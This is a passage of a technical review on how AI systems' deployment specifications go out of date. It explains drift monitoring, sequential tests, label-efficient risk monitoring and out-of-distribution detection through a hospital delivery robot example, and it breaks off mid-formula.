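# Keeping the specification of an AI system's deployment conditions up to date

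## What a deployment specification says and how it goes out of date

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it under chosen conditions, such as particular roads and weather for a driverless car, particular patients and scanners for a program that reads X-rays, or particular tools and websites for a software agent. The system's deployment specification is the written statement of those conditions. Buyers and regulators read it to learn where the system should work, and testers read it to decide what to test. Conditions keep changing after release, so a test result that was accurate on the day of release can mislead people a year later, even if the system itself has not changed.

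This is possible because a score depends on both the system and the conditions in which it was tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It recognises 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's ratio of dogs to cats, about 3 to 4, it is 90.7%. All three figures are correct for the same program. Suppose the seller has promised 90%. If dogs make up a share *d* of the pictures, the accuracy is 95 − 10*d* percent, so the promise holds until dogs are more than half of the pictures. It then fails even though the program has not changed, and the old test report does not show the failure.

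Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the deployment domain is part of the evaluation claim, not a qualification to add afterwards. Their main case is the disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with California's motor-vehicle department, which count the occasions when the automation stopped driving or a human took over. Each company picked its own vehicles, routes and surroundings, so a low count can come from a good system or from easy streets. Lin and colleagues are concerned with comparisons between companies, but the argument also applies to one company at two dates. If the streets have changed in between, last year's figure and this year's service belong to different domains. The paper is a position paper with no safety estimates of its own, but Wiesbrock's arithmetic is enough to support this point.

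Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, propose that every published score state its scope (task, language, class of model and date) and a validity window, after which the evaluation has to be repeated. They suggest weeks for crowd ratings and months for a controlled human study, but they have not measured how fast either kind of evidence goes out of date. Few people have studied validity over time for AI agents. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating such systems and put 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, so the counts are rough, but the gap is wide.

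### The operational design domain

The most developed deployment specifications come from automated driving, where they are called operational design domains (ODDs). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A brief disturbance does not necessarily put a vehicle outside its ODD. In another example, a highway feature that needs visible lane lines keeps driving over a short faded stretch, and prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

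*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists factors, such as rainfall or junction type, with their permitted ranges. ISO's standard on writing ODDs for road vehicles (2023) groups the factors into scenery, environmental conditions (weather, lighting and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The ontology records relations among factors. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. A list of ranges alone would allow combinations that never occur, or that the system cannot handle even though it can handle each value separately. According to Christensen and colleagues, experts can often state the ranges but find many of the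 relations almost impossible to write down in advance. Many specifications are therefore incomplete from the start.

Suppose the makers of a hospital delivery robot specify three factors with two values each: the floor is dry or wet, the lighting is day or night, and the corridor is empty or crowded. A cell is one combination of values, such as wet floor, night, crowded corridor. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and the makers have tested the robot adequately in every one. Even a specification this small has relations between factors to record. For example, if the cleaners mop in the evening, wet floors and night lighting will tend to occur together.

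The specification may also have to include rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on layered safety checks for language-model agents, gives the example of a robot that can physically get through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. In that scheme, the rule is part of the ODD, and the safety guarantees lapse when the robot breaks it, however well it drives.

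### Specified, tested and actual conditions

People easily confuse the conditions in a system's specification, the conditions in its tests and the conditions it meets in use. The conditions it meets in use, whether or not the specification lists them, are its target operational domain, which BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines as the "real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment". Unlike an operational design domain (ODD), which describes a product, a target operational domain describes the surroundings in which the product is used.

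ISO is slightly inconsistent about how the two relate. It says in one passage that the target operational domain is often larger than the ODD, and in another that the ODD of any system working there should include the whole domain. The first is best read as a description of what happens, and the second as what a city or hospital should demand. ISO also says that in practice no ODD will list everything in the target operational domain. ASAM (2025), an association, publishes a machine-readable format for ODDs that provides for both domains. While drafting it, ASAM accepted that an ODD can be complete only relative to some reference list, because the possible factors are endless.

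Testers can fairly easily find a condition that is in the specification but missing from the tests by comparing the two documents, as ISO requires developers to do. To find a condition that the system encounters but the specification omits, someone has to observe the hospital or road where the system is used. ISO's standard does not cover requirements for monitoring deployment conditions.

Coverage is the share of the conditions, specified or actual, for which there is adequate test evidence. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, a paper on automated driving, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) define it more narrowly as the degree to which scenarios from real-world data cover an ODD, and they accept that there is no single best way to measure it. Coverage of the specified conditions can differ from coverage of the actual ones. The hospital robot has full coverage of its specification,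 since the makers tested all eight cells, but those cells may be only part of what it meets in the corridors. Coverage is stale when it was adequate for the old conditions and people report it as if it still held for the present ones. They can't tell this from the percentage, because neither the number of tested cells nor the number of specified cells has changed.

Other fields write deployment specifications under other names, and some have adopted the ODD itself. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) cites its use for the remote driving of trains, and Christensen and colleagues report that Europe's aviation safety agency applies the idea to any AI-based system. The maker of a medical device states an intended use and a patient population. For a software agent, the specification is largely a list of tools and permissions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating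 AI systems, adds the model, prompts, retrieval sources, memory and workflow. Several of these are parts of the agent as much as of its surroundings, so a change in an agent's conditions is hard to separate from a change in the product. In either case the old evidence should be reviewed, because, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), results for one configuration are not evidence about a materially different one just because the product has kept its name.

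For an open-ended assistant, the nearest equivalent is a list of kinds of user and request, and it is much harder to say where that list should stop. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a working group of robotics engineers, makes a related point about robots in people's homes. The ODD suits vehicles because roads are relatively structured. Homes vary in other ways, and engineers still have to work out a version of the ODD that fits them.

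### Five kinds of change

Known conditions can become more or less common. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous car that drives in the same city all year. The streets and the software stay the same, but rain, darkness and glare are more common in winter. The paper therefore treats a target operational domain as a probability distribution over scenarios, because a plain set would record only which scenarios can occur. In its worked example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer. A good winter record therefore gives some support to a claim about summer, but a good summer record would make the car look safer in winter than it is. Every test remains valid for its own cell, but the overall figure gives the cells the wrong weights. The hospital robot would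 have the same problem if the pharmacy moved most of its deliveries to the night.

A factor can also take a new value. For example, a radiology department may buy a scanner model that the specification does not list, or a software company may release a new version of a tool that an agent uses. The factor is already in the specification, so anyone who compares the listed values with purchase records or logs can see that the new one is missing. Results for similar scanners may give some idea of how the system will perform on the new model, but nobody has tested it there.

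A factor that only later starts to matter is harder to catch. Suppose the hospital puts its lifts under wireless control, so that the robot has to call them by radio. Whether a delivery arrives now depends on signal strength. The makers didn't list signal strength, because it used to make no difference, and they didn't record it. Nobody knows how strong the signal was in the old tests, so it is unclear what their results are now evidence for.

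Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about, and that an autonomous system may itself change its environment. Staff who learn that the robot always gives way may begin to step out in front of it. Leahy and colleagues also want methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model of that envelope is wrong. An alarm built on the listed factors can detect when the robot leaves its envelope, but it is of little use when the list itself is wrong.

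Sometimes the right answer changes while the input stays the same. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers will keep asking about returns in the same words, but the assistant's old answer will be wrong. The hospital's robot has the same problem if the hospital changes the hours when robots may use the main corridor. Software that looks for unusual inputs will not detect either change. Rerunning the old tests does not help, because their stored answers are also out of date. The uncorrected system would get the same score as before, and a corrected one would score lower.

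A condition listed in the specification may cause no trouble for one system but do damage when many systems meet it at once. A robot that finds the lift out of order calls a porter, but twenty robots in the same position all call the same porter. Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Running test cases one at a time and counting the failures relies on the cases being independent. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists independence among the assumptions that can fail in use. This does not mean that all earlier claims about a system lapse on deployment, but none of them stays valid automatically.

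Because of these differences, a single expiry date probably can't serve for a whole body of evidence. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes estimating a decay rate for each class of evidence in its own domain, and timing recertification by that rate instead of by the calendar. This seems reasonable for frequencies that shift slowly. But a new scanner or returns policy arrives on a particular day, and the evidence for the affected cases loses most of its value then. A review date based on an average rate would be too late for a system that had just changed, and earlier than necessary for most others.

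### The emergency lighting

The hospital now installs dim emergency lamps that light the corridors when the mains power fails. The robot's specification covers only day and night lighting. The robot may encounter emergency lighting on dry or wet floors and in empty or crowded corridors, and nobody has tested it in any of these conditions. The test report still shows eight cells out of eight. Someone has to notice the new condition, measure how much of the old evidence still applies, and revise the specification and its tests.

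## Detecting changes in conditions the specification already names

Changes in conditions that the robot's specification names are easier to detect than changes in conditions it omits, such as the emergency lamps. Suppose the hospital pharmacy moves some of its deliveries to the night. Night lighting is one of the specified values, so the makers can count how often the robot works in it and compare the count with an earlier one. Software that repeats such comparisons is called a drift monitor.

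### How a drift monitor works

The makers first decide what to log. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Engineers can log facts about the flight, such as position, speed and weather, or properties of each picture, such as brightness and contrast. They can also log features, the numbers that the neural network computes internally from the picture. Features sometimes respond to conditions that nobody has named, but they are hard to interpret. A shift in feature 212, for example, doesn't show whether the lighting or the weather caused it. For named conditions, logging the conditions themselves is usually more useful.

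The makers then choose a reference window, such as the robot's first three months, and a recent window, such as the past week. They calculate a statistic that measures the difference between the two, and set a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) cites Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) on using it to detect shifts in data. For a factor with a few values, the statistic can be the difference in each value's share of the data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several others for measured quantities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is general-purpose, the Anderson–Darling test is better at detecting changes in rare extremes, and maximum mean discrepancy can compare many quantities at once.

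The threshold determines how many cases the monitor needs. Suppose a wet floor, night lighting and a crowded corridor have so far occurred together in 1% of deliveries, and the makers want to know if this share doubles. They choose a one-sided significance level of 5%, so that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the share has not risen. They also choose a power of 80%, so that the test detects a real doubling 80% of the time. If *p* is the old share and *q* the new one, they need roughly this many recent deliveries:

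*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes 792 deliveries, and detecting a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 80,000. For small shares the formula comes to about 8/*p*, so the window has to be long enough for about eight occurrences at the old rate or sixteen at the new one. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would need eight days for the 1% cell and more than two years for the 0.01% cell.

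These figures are optimistic because they assume that the makers know the old share exactly. If the makers have to estimate it from a reference window of the same size, they need about 1,800 deliveries in each window to notice the change from 1% to 2%. The formula also assumes that deliveries are independent, but wet floors and crowds affect consecutive deliveries, so one burst pipe can put forty deliveries in the same cell.

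Monitoring more factors produces more false alarms. If the makers test fifty factors every day at the 5% level, they will get 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day on average when nothing has changed. If the factors are independent, 92% of days will have at least one. The makers could divide the level by fifty and test each factor at 0.1%, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day. That still allows false alarms on about 18 days a year, and detecting the doubling from 1% to 2% then takes about 1,800 deliveries instead of 800.

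Many organisations have not yet decided what to measure or what to compare it with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and whether anyone had established a performance baseline. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The report records difficulties that practitioners raised, but does not estimate how common each one is.

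### Checking continuously

A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if someone decides in advance how much data to collect and then tests once, but monitoring means testing repeatedly. Farran points out that a daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if the model is perfectly stable. If each day's data are independent, the expected number is about 18.

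In some products, one language model, the judge, scores the output of another. A common way to monitor the judge is to test its recent scores against human ones after every new score. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran this procedure at the 5% significance level on streams of scores in which nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

A sequential test can run continuously because it accumulates evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the cell that used to make up 1% of deliveries now makes up 2%. Each delivery in the cell multiplies the stake by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each delivery outside it multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the share is still 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share has risen to 2%, the stake tends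 to grow.

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. The probability of ever reaching 20 in the fair game is at most 5%, because otherwise a gambler who always stopped at 20 would leave with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with a stake of 1. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole period of monitoring, so the makers can look at the stake after every delivery without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If they watch fifty factors, they can raise the alarm level to 50/α = 1,000 and keep the same overall guarantee.

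The guarantee adds little delay if the share has already doubled when the betting starts. The stake then takes between about 770 and 940 deliveries on average to reach 20, close to the 800 of the one-off test. A later change takes longer to detect because the gambler first has to win back earlier losses. After 1,000 deliveries with ten in the cell, exactly as expected, the stake has fallen to about 0.04.

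Farran deals with this by dividing the initial stake among many bets, one starting at each case. The bet that starts at case τ gets a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). There is then a fresh bet whenever a change occurs, but a late bet starts with very little money. The one that starts at the 1,000th case gets about a millionth of the stake and may have to grow 20-million-fold to trigger the alarm by itself.

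People who can tolerate an occasional false alarm may prefer a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested their method with both kinds of guarantee. On bicycle-hire data, the method took an average of 190 cases to detect a harmful change when the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. It took 156 when the guarantee was an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm. The weaker guarantee seems more sensible for a system that will run for years and whose operators can investigate an alarm with little effort.

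### When the right answer changes

None of this helps detect a change like the shop's new returns policy, which leaves both the customers' questions and the assistant's replies as they were. A monitor that records only the questions and replies receives data with the same distribution whether or not the policy has changed, so its chance of detecting the change is no better than its false alarm rate, whatever statistic it uses and however much unlabelled data it collects.

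Someone has to supply labels, the correct answers, for at least some recent cases. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good labelled data among the main barriers to monitoring. They rely partly on Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels collected after release as often delayed, costly or unavailable. This raises the question of how few labels are enough.

With labels, the makers can test directly whether the error rate has risen. A test that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2021 calculates an upper bound on the error rate before release and a lower bound on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an agreed tolerance. Both bounds allow for chance, and the lower bound remains valid however often people check it.

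Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels needed by using a second model to predict the missing ones, then correcting the resulting estimate with the true labels they have. Suppose the predictions imply that the deployed model has a 10% error rate on the unlabelled cases, and that on the labelled cases its true error rate is 3 points higher than the predictions imply. The corrected estimate is 13%. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

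In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each time step brought one labelled case and fifteen unlabelled ones. They added increasing noise to the pictures shown to an image classifier, and its error rate passed the agreed limit at step 600. Their monitor, which also used guesses about the unlabelled cases, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no labels never did. For a language model that began to receive harder questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The guesses shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, a useful but modest improvement. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. Monitors without labels can also offer guarantees, but only under assumptions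 about the deployed model that are hard to check.

A team can also choose which cases to label. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) examines how long it takes to detect a rise in errors when there is money to label only a fraction *b* of cases. At *b* = 1%, a team that labels every hundredth case may have to wait 99 cases after a change before it gets any evidence. Cao proved that no rule that picks cases using only earlier labels can avoid this wait. For small budgets, the worst-case delay is at least about (log *A*)/*h* + 1/*b*. *A* increases as the limit on false alarms gets stricter, and *h* increases as the new error rate gets further above the highest acceptable one. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if every case has a label, and the second is the wait for the next label.

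Monitoring the inputs can remove most of this wait if they change along with the error rate. In Cao's method, an unusual block of inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. Cao tested it on US census data with one model that predicted income and another that predicted travel time. When the inputs changed along with the error rate, the best of three rules that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's method to detect the change.

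When Cao changed the right answers and left the inputs alone, the method mostly failed. With labels for 0.2% of the travel-time cases, it did not detect the change within 200,000 cases in any of the 500 runs. A combined version, which also labels some cases regardless of the inputs, missed the change in 49 runs. The combined version has to divide its labels between the two jobs, but a team that cannot rule out changes like the new returns policy should use it anyway.

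Many teams get their labels from a language-model judge, whose supplier may update it without notice. A fall in the scores could then mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li distinguishes the two with an anchor set (a fixed collection of test cases) scored by people. The current judge regularly rescores these cases. Since the cases and the human scores stay the same, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human ones.

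Li's monitor attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs where the judge's version changed silently, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge received stricter instructions. The monitor cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item, and a cheaper, less sensitive version cost 21% as much. However, an anchor set would not reveal the new returns policy, because its human scores would still be high for the old answer.

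### Harmful and harmless shifts

Monitors that check only inputs also raise alarms that are correct but unimportant. Cao's income model was trained on Californian data, where its error rate was 17.1%. Inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based on the size of the input shift would treat the two places alike.

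Dolin and colleagues therefore want separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. The performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance that people set in advance according to what matters clinically. A drop within that tolerance does not trigger an alarm, however much data has accumulated. Data tests without a tolerance will, with enough cases, detect differences too small to matter.

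An average can still hide a serious failure in one cell, so Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether errors have moved to different kinds of case. In Li's results, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a slight fall in a product's quality on a single topic, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it at the same budgets. The drawback of separate tests is that each has fewer cases and the alarm level has to rise with the number of tests.

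Prinster and colleagues try to avoid unnecessary alarms with a method called WATCH. For each new case, it measures how far the model's prediction was from the right answer and ranks this error among the errors on reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so WATCH tests whether some have become more common. When the mix of inputs shifts, it gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the current ones, so that it raises an alarm only if the errors are unusual for the current mix.

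In one experiment on medical spending, the mix of people changed after 500 cases, but the model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least as often as intended. The unadjusted method raised an alarm and WATCH did not. In another experiment, the researchers brightened some of the pictures shown to an image classifier. WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes but did for the most severe.

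WATCH was also fast when the relation between inputs and right answers changed. Over 200 runs on each of three datasets, it raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Part of the difference may be because WATCH responds to any unexplained change in the pattern of errors, whereas the older test, as used here, responds only when the true value falls outside the prediction range too often. WATCH needs the right answer for every case, so its speed is of little use where labels arrive months late.

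WATCH has a second monitor that tracks only the inputs, which helps to find the cause of an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the adjustment to work. If only the main one does, the right answers have probably changed. The people in charge need to know which happened, because they might collect tests for the new conditions in the first case but would have to correct the stored answers in the old tests in the second.

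Harmless shifts can also use up the labelling budget. Cao's method was meant to label at most 1% of cases, and it stayed within that limit only while the inputs resembled the California data. After the harmless move to DC, it requested labels for more than 99.7% of cases. Anyone who uses inputs to trigger labelling needs a separate limit on spending after a shift.

Whether a shift is harmless also depends on what is being decided. The move to DC did not call for a new model, but it made the 17.1% error rate wrong for the model's new location. The maintainer of a deployment specification would want to record such a shift even though it caused no harm. Researchers have developed these tests mainly to decide when to repair or replace a model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on risk decisions, notes that nobody had yet used them to check whether the evidence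 relied on to govern a system is still sufficient.

### Slow drift and the reference window

Many monitors compare each week with the one before, so they rarely detect gradual changes. Suppose the share of night deliveries rises steadily from 10% to 20% over a year, and the robot makes 700 deliveries a week. The share rises by about 0.2 percentage points a week, but chance alone typically changes it by almost 2 points from one week to the next, so the weekly test will probably never detect the trend. If the makers instead compare each week with the first, the gap after six months is 5 points, nearly three times what chance would typically produce.

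A reference that keeps growing has a similar weakness. Farran's monitor ranks each new observation among all the earlier ones, so it needs no separate reference period. After a change, however, the new observations join the reference and gradually come to look normal. The monitor has to detect the change before that happens, and a long stable history can further delay detection.

The way a monitor summarizes recent data can also hide a change. Zhang and colleagues test the average error rate since release. Suppose that rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then errors jump to 15%, and the limit is 7%. The average does not reach the limit until 250 steps after the jump, so the monitor has nothing to detect before then. This may be acceptable for a team that wants to ignore brief disturbances, but the longer a system has performed well, the longer the monitor takes to detect that it has become worse.

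The usual remedy is to keep the reference fixed. The specification can provide this reference if it states how often each condition should occur as well as which conditions can occur, as Wiesbrock proposes. The makers can then compare the logs directly with the document that the tests were meant to cover. They only need to write down the overall frequency of each value and the main dependencies, such as wet floors being more common in the evening. Software then calculates the frequencies of the combinations.

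A fixed reference causes its own false alarms. A car whose reference comes from summer will trigger one every winter. Its makers can keep a separate reference for each season, but this requires at least a year of data. If the hospital decides to keep its new night deliveries, the monitor will keep raising alarms until someone approves a new reference. A monitor that updated its own reference wouldn't need this approval, but it could incorporate a harmful change into the reference before anyone had looked at it.

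Even with a fixed reference, gradual change within a small group of cases is hard to detect because there are so few samples. Dolin and colleagues list it as an open problem. If a cell makes up 0.01% of deliveries, the robot that makes 100 a day will enter it about once every hundred days. Twenty robots in similar corridors would collect the 80,000 deliveries in 40 days instead of 800, if their makers pool the logs and the conditions really are alike.

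## Finding conditions the specification does not name

When the hospital's mains power fails and the emergency lamps come on, the robot's light sensor gives a low reading and the software logs "night". Night is a permitted value, so nothing in the log looks wrong. The software has to assign every run to one of only eight cells. A long power cut might produce enough extra night runs to set off the drift monitor, but whoever investigated the alarm would find only that an ordinary value had become more frequent. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of coverage measures that rely on predefined tags, including de Gelder and colleagues', because such measures cannot detect a scenario that no tag describes.

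The robot's makers need to recognise a single strange run when it happens, so that someone can investigate it. They also need to estimate how much is still missing from their records, which is a different problem because they have no examples of what is missing.

### Flagging a single unusual input

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how much it differs from the data used to build or test a model, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors examine the input itself. For their runway-finding system, Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each training picture: brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy (roughly how varied the pixels are). They flagged any later picture in which one of the four was more extreme than in almost all the training pictures.

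Many other detectors rely on the model they are meant to monitor. They flag an input if the model is unsure of its answer, or if the input produces internal features far from the usual ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method tests whether the input is new. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs did not need to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog.

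In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and a feature-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of abnormal pictures. Larger models did better, but results improved slowly with size.

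Training a model with an extra class for everything else seems to help mainly with new inputs of the same kind as that class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It could then recognise bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the original classes.

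*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a detector on a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The test used 500 ordinary starting scenes and 1,400 scenes altered in one of seven ways. The detector flagged 84.6% of the altered scenes and 6.2% of the ordinary ones. It caught every change of camera position, but only 72.5% of changes in lighting and 61% of changes in the layout of objects. The detector had already seen all seven kinds of alteration, though the tasks in each test were new to it. A second classifier then identified the kind of alteration with 91% accuracy, but it could only choose among those seven, so it would have mislabeled any other kind.

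Even these rates would produce many false alarms if novel conditions were rare. If one run in a hundred were altered, only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. The arm also completed its task in 751 of the 1,400 altered runs, so a genuine alarm often does not mean the system is about to fail.

A flag from an out-of-distribution detector doesn't show what is wrong. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may include very few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn some other European sign because of how its developers set up the training. All three signs can produce the same flag, but the Chinese sign calls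 for a decision about the specification, the rare sign for more data and tests, and the badly learned sign for a better model.

Dario and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by giving each its own monitor. One compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits in the ODD, one checked the four picture properties, and one looked for unusual values in the last layer of the runway detector. Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test pictures. With all three, undetected errors fell to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected correctly handled pictures, which made up 31.1% of the test set.

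Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the pictures and caught 48% of the errors, only slightly more than the 41% that rejecting as many pictures at random would have caught. The picture-property monitor alone rejected 19% and caught 20%, which is hardly better than chance. The last-layer monitor caught the same share of errors while rejecting only 11%. However, in these figures a rejection is wrong whenever the detector found the runway. Someone maintaining a specification would consider a rejection correct if the aircraft was outside the permitted approach, even if the detector found the runway.

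The picture-property monitor was much better at detecting some kinds of artificial damage than others. It rejected 99.8% of the pictures with the mildest noise. But when Dario and colleagues applied a medium blur, like the view through frosted glass, it rejected 19.4%, almost the same share as for undamaged pictures, although the runway detector's error rate had nearly doubled. The blur apparently changed the four properties very little. The ODD monitor could not detect artificial fog because it had no weather data, even though the ODD requires clear weather. A monitor can therefore miss a condition that the specification names if nobody records data on it.

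The usual evaluations of detectors miss some novel conditions. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the standard scores for object-finding systems measure whether a detector flags the system's wrong answers. If the system overlooks a camel, there is no answer to flag, so the score does not count the omission. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* considers changes in a system's behavior that leave the distribution of its data looking normal. For example, if the hospital switches to a floor polish that makes the robot's wheels slip slightly, the robot will turn less for the same steering command, but each sensor reading may stay within its usual range.

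None of these experiments tested a current general-purpose model that can describe pictures. Such a model might well mention the emergency lamps if asked what was unusual about the corridor. The detectors that researchers have tested are probably best used to choose which runs people should look at.

### Reports, requests for help and unexplained failures

People often notice a new condition before any software detects it. A porter who knows that the power is off, for example, can report it. Near misses are also worth recording, because the log may list a delivery as successful even though a nurse had to jump out of the robot's way.

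Requests for help are useful because they arrive while people can still examine the condition. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of driverless-car safety, but also wants people to take its effectiveness more seriously. The system must first detect that it needs help, so a robot that classifies emergency lighting as an ordinary night will not request it.

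Errors that a model makes with confidence are the hardest to find. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that such errors tend to occur in clusters. If all the dogs in the training pictures are black and all the cats are white or brown, the model may learn to rely on colour and then call every white dog a cat. The paper's method groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, and asks a person for the right answer to one case from each group. It then asks more of the remaining questions about groups where errors have turned up, while still sampling the others.

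The robot's makers can do something similar with failures. Suppose the robot usually fails once in a thousand runs on dry floors, at night, in empty corridors, and then fails nine times in one evening under the same conditions. The three listed factors don't explain this, so someone should ask what else the nine runs had in common. The times would match the power cut. But this works only if the log includes times, or something else that separates these runs from other night runs. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume the same of their method and note that without informative features, no algorithm can do better than blind search.

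A team can also track how often people report conditions that nobody anticipated. A falling rate may mean the specification is becoming more complete, while a rising rate may mean that conditions have changed or that the system has become worse at handling them. The rate is a poor measure of how many conditions the specification still misses, though, because people mostly report trouble. If the system handles a new condition well, the team may never hear about it, even though they have no test evidence for it.

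### Estimating how much remains unseen

Suppose the makers now log every run in more detail than the specification requires, including the corridor, floor surface, brightness and number of people, and treat each combination as a condition. After *n* runs, the missing mass is the total probability of the conditions that have not yet appeared, which is the chance that the next run will be in a new condition.

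The makers can estimate this chance by imagining that they remove one run and check whether its condition occurs among the rest. It does not if that condition occurred exactly once. Let *f*₁ be the number of conditions seen exactly once. Then *f*₁ of the *n* runs would each have been new to a record of the other *n* − 1, so the chance that a further run is new is about

missing mass ≈ *f*₁/*n*

This is the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. The algebra gives the same result. A condition with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* runs with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all conditions and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of *f*₁/*n*:

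Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

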